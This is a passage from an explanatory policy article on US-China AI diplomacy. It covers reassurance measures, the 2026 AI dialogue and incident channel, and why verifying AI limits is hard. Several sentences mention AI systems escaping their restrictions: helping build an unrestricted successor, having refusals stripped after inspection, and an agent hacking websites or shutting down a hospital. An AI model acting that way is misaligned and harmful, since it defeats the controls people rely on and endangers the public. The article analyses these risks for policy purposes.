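Governments also change. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant this as reassurance, but his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections and his term ends in January 2029, so a Chinese planner worried about the 2030s had little reason to be reassured.

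Patell and Guest also consider measures that would remove the option of threatening a rival's survival. The United States might build AI that lacked the abilities needed for such a threat or refused to help with one, or weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. If Beijing were certain that such a measure worked, it wouldn't matter who was president. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. A model restricted to peaceful research might still make discoveries that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the restrictions.

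Two more modest steps could begin now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. But even steps like these can backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new Pentagon rules for secret AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were on the way. Beijing could then take rules meant to reassure it about American intentions as evidence of American capability.

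### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest think their measures would probably fail if Beijing were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. But Beijing is unlikely to be certain, and its doubt makes Washington's task easier.

Suppose a package of measures persuades the official that the chance of Washington exploiting its lead is 45 per cent rather than 80. If he is certain of the lead, he puts the danger at 45 per cent, still above the 40 per cent at which attacking makes sense. If he is only 83 per cent sure of the lead, he puts the danger at 37 per cent and has no reason to attack. If American capability is large, openness about it can therefore undo some of the benefit of reassuring him about American intentions.

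The reassurance can also be temporary. Patell and Guest note that rivals who expect to catch up or gain some other advantage need to believe in American restraint only until they do.

### The talks that began in September

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting incidents.

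The White House and China's State Council made almost identical announcements, which appear side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange and a channel for incidents. The White House wrote "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", "by November 2026" and "for SI incidents", where the State Council wrote "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", "in November 2026" and "for AI incidents".

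Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," and the White House said he and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Chinese reader who didn't know Trump's habit could mistake a routine American document for a claim about superintelligence in the usual sense, the technology Beijing has most reason to fear.

The two leaders' remarks were further apart. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The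 Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't act on its own in major military operations. According to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. That account doesn't mention military decisions, so the specific promise rests on the American version. United Daily News reported that the two sides had set 27 November for the next AI dialogue, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

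The Chinese and American militaries have their own channels for talks. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two militaries met in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### What the talks could verify

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious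 enough to pass on.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did this in China, Washington could use the channel to explain within hours that it was an accident. But a deliberate attacker would also call it an accident, so Beijing could learn little from the message alone. Washington would need to send records of the agent's actions for Chinese investigators to compare with the hospital's own. Those records might also reveal how capable the agent was and which software flaws it had used. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

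Talks about testing could lead the two sides to agree on common tests. Each could then run them on the other's released models and wouldn't have to trust the other's results, but neither could test the other's unreleased models this way.

Beijing could rely on an American promise to limit American AI only if it knew that the models it could see were safe and that there were no others. Patell and Guest explain why both are hard to verify. Someone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove its refusals, so a model that passes an inspection may behave differently a week later. Ruling out hidden models could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, and satellites would help mainly with the biggest sites.

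Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House and RAND volume, add that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards for marking military systems, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Inspectors could then tell which systems were military, but not how a government planned to use them.

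The promise Bessent described in Shenzhen would be among the hardest to check. The same targeting software can wait for a person's approval or act without it, and a government could change that setting during a war.
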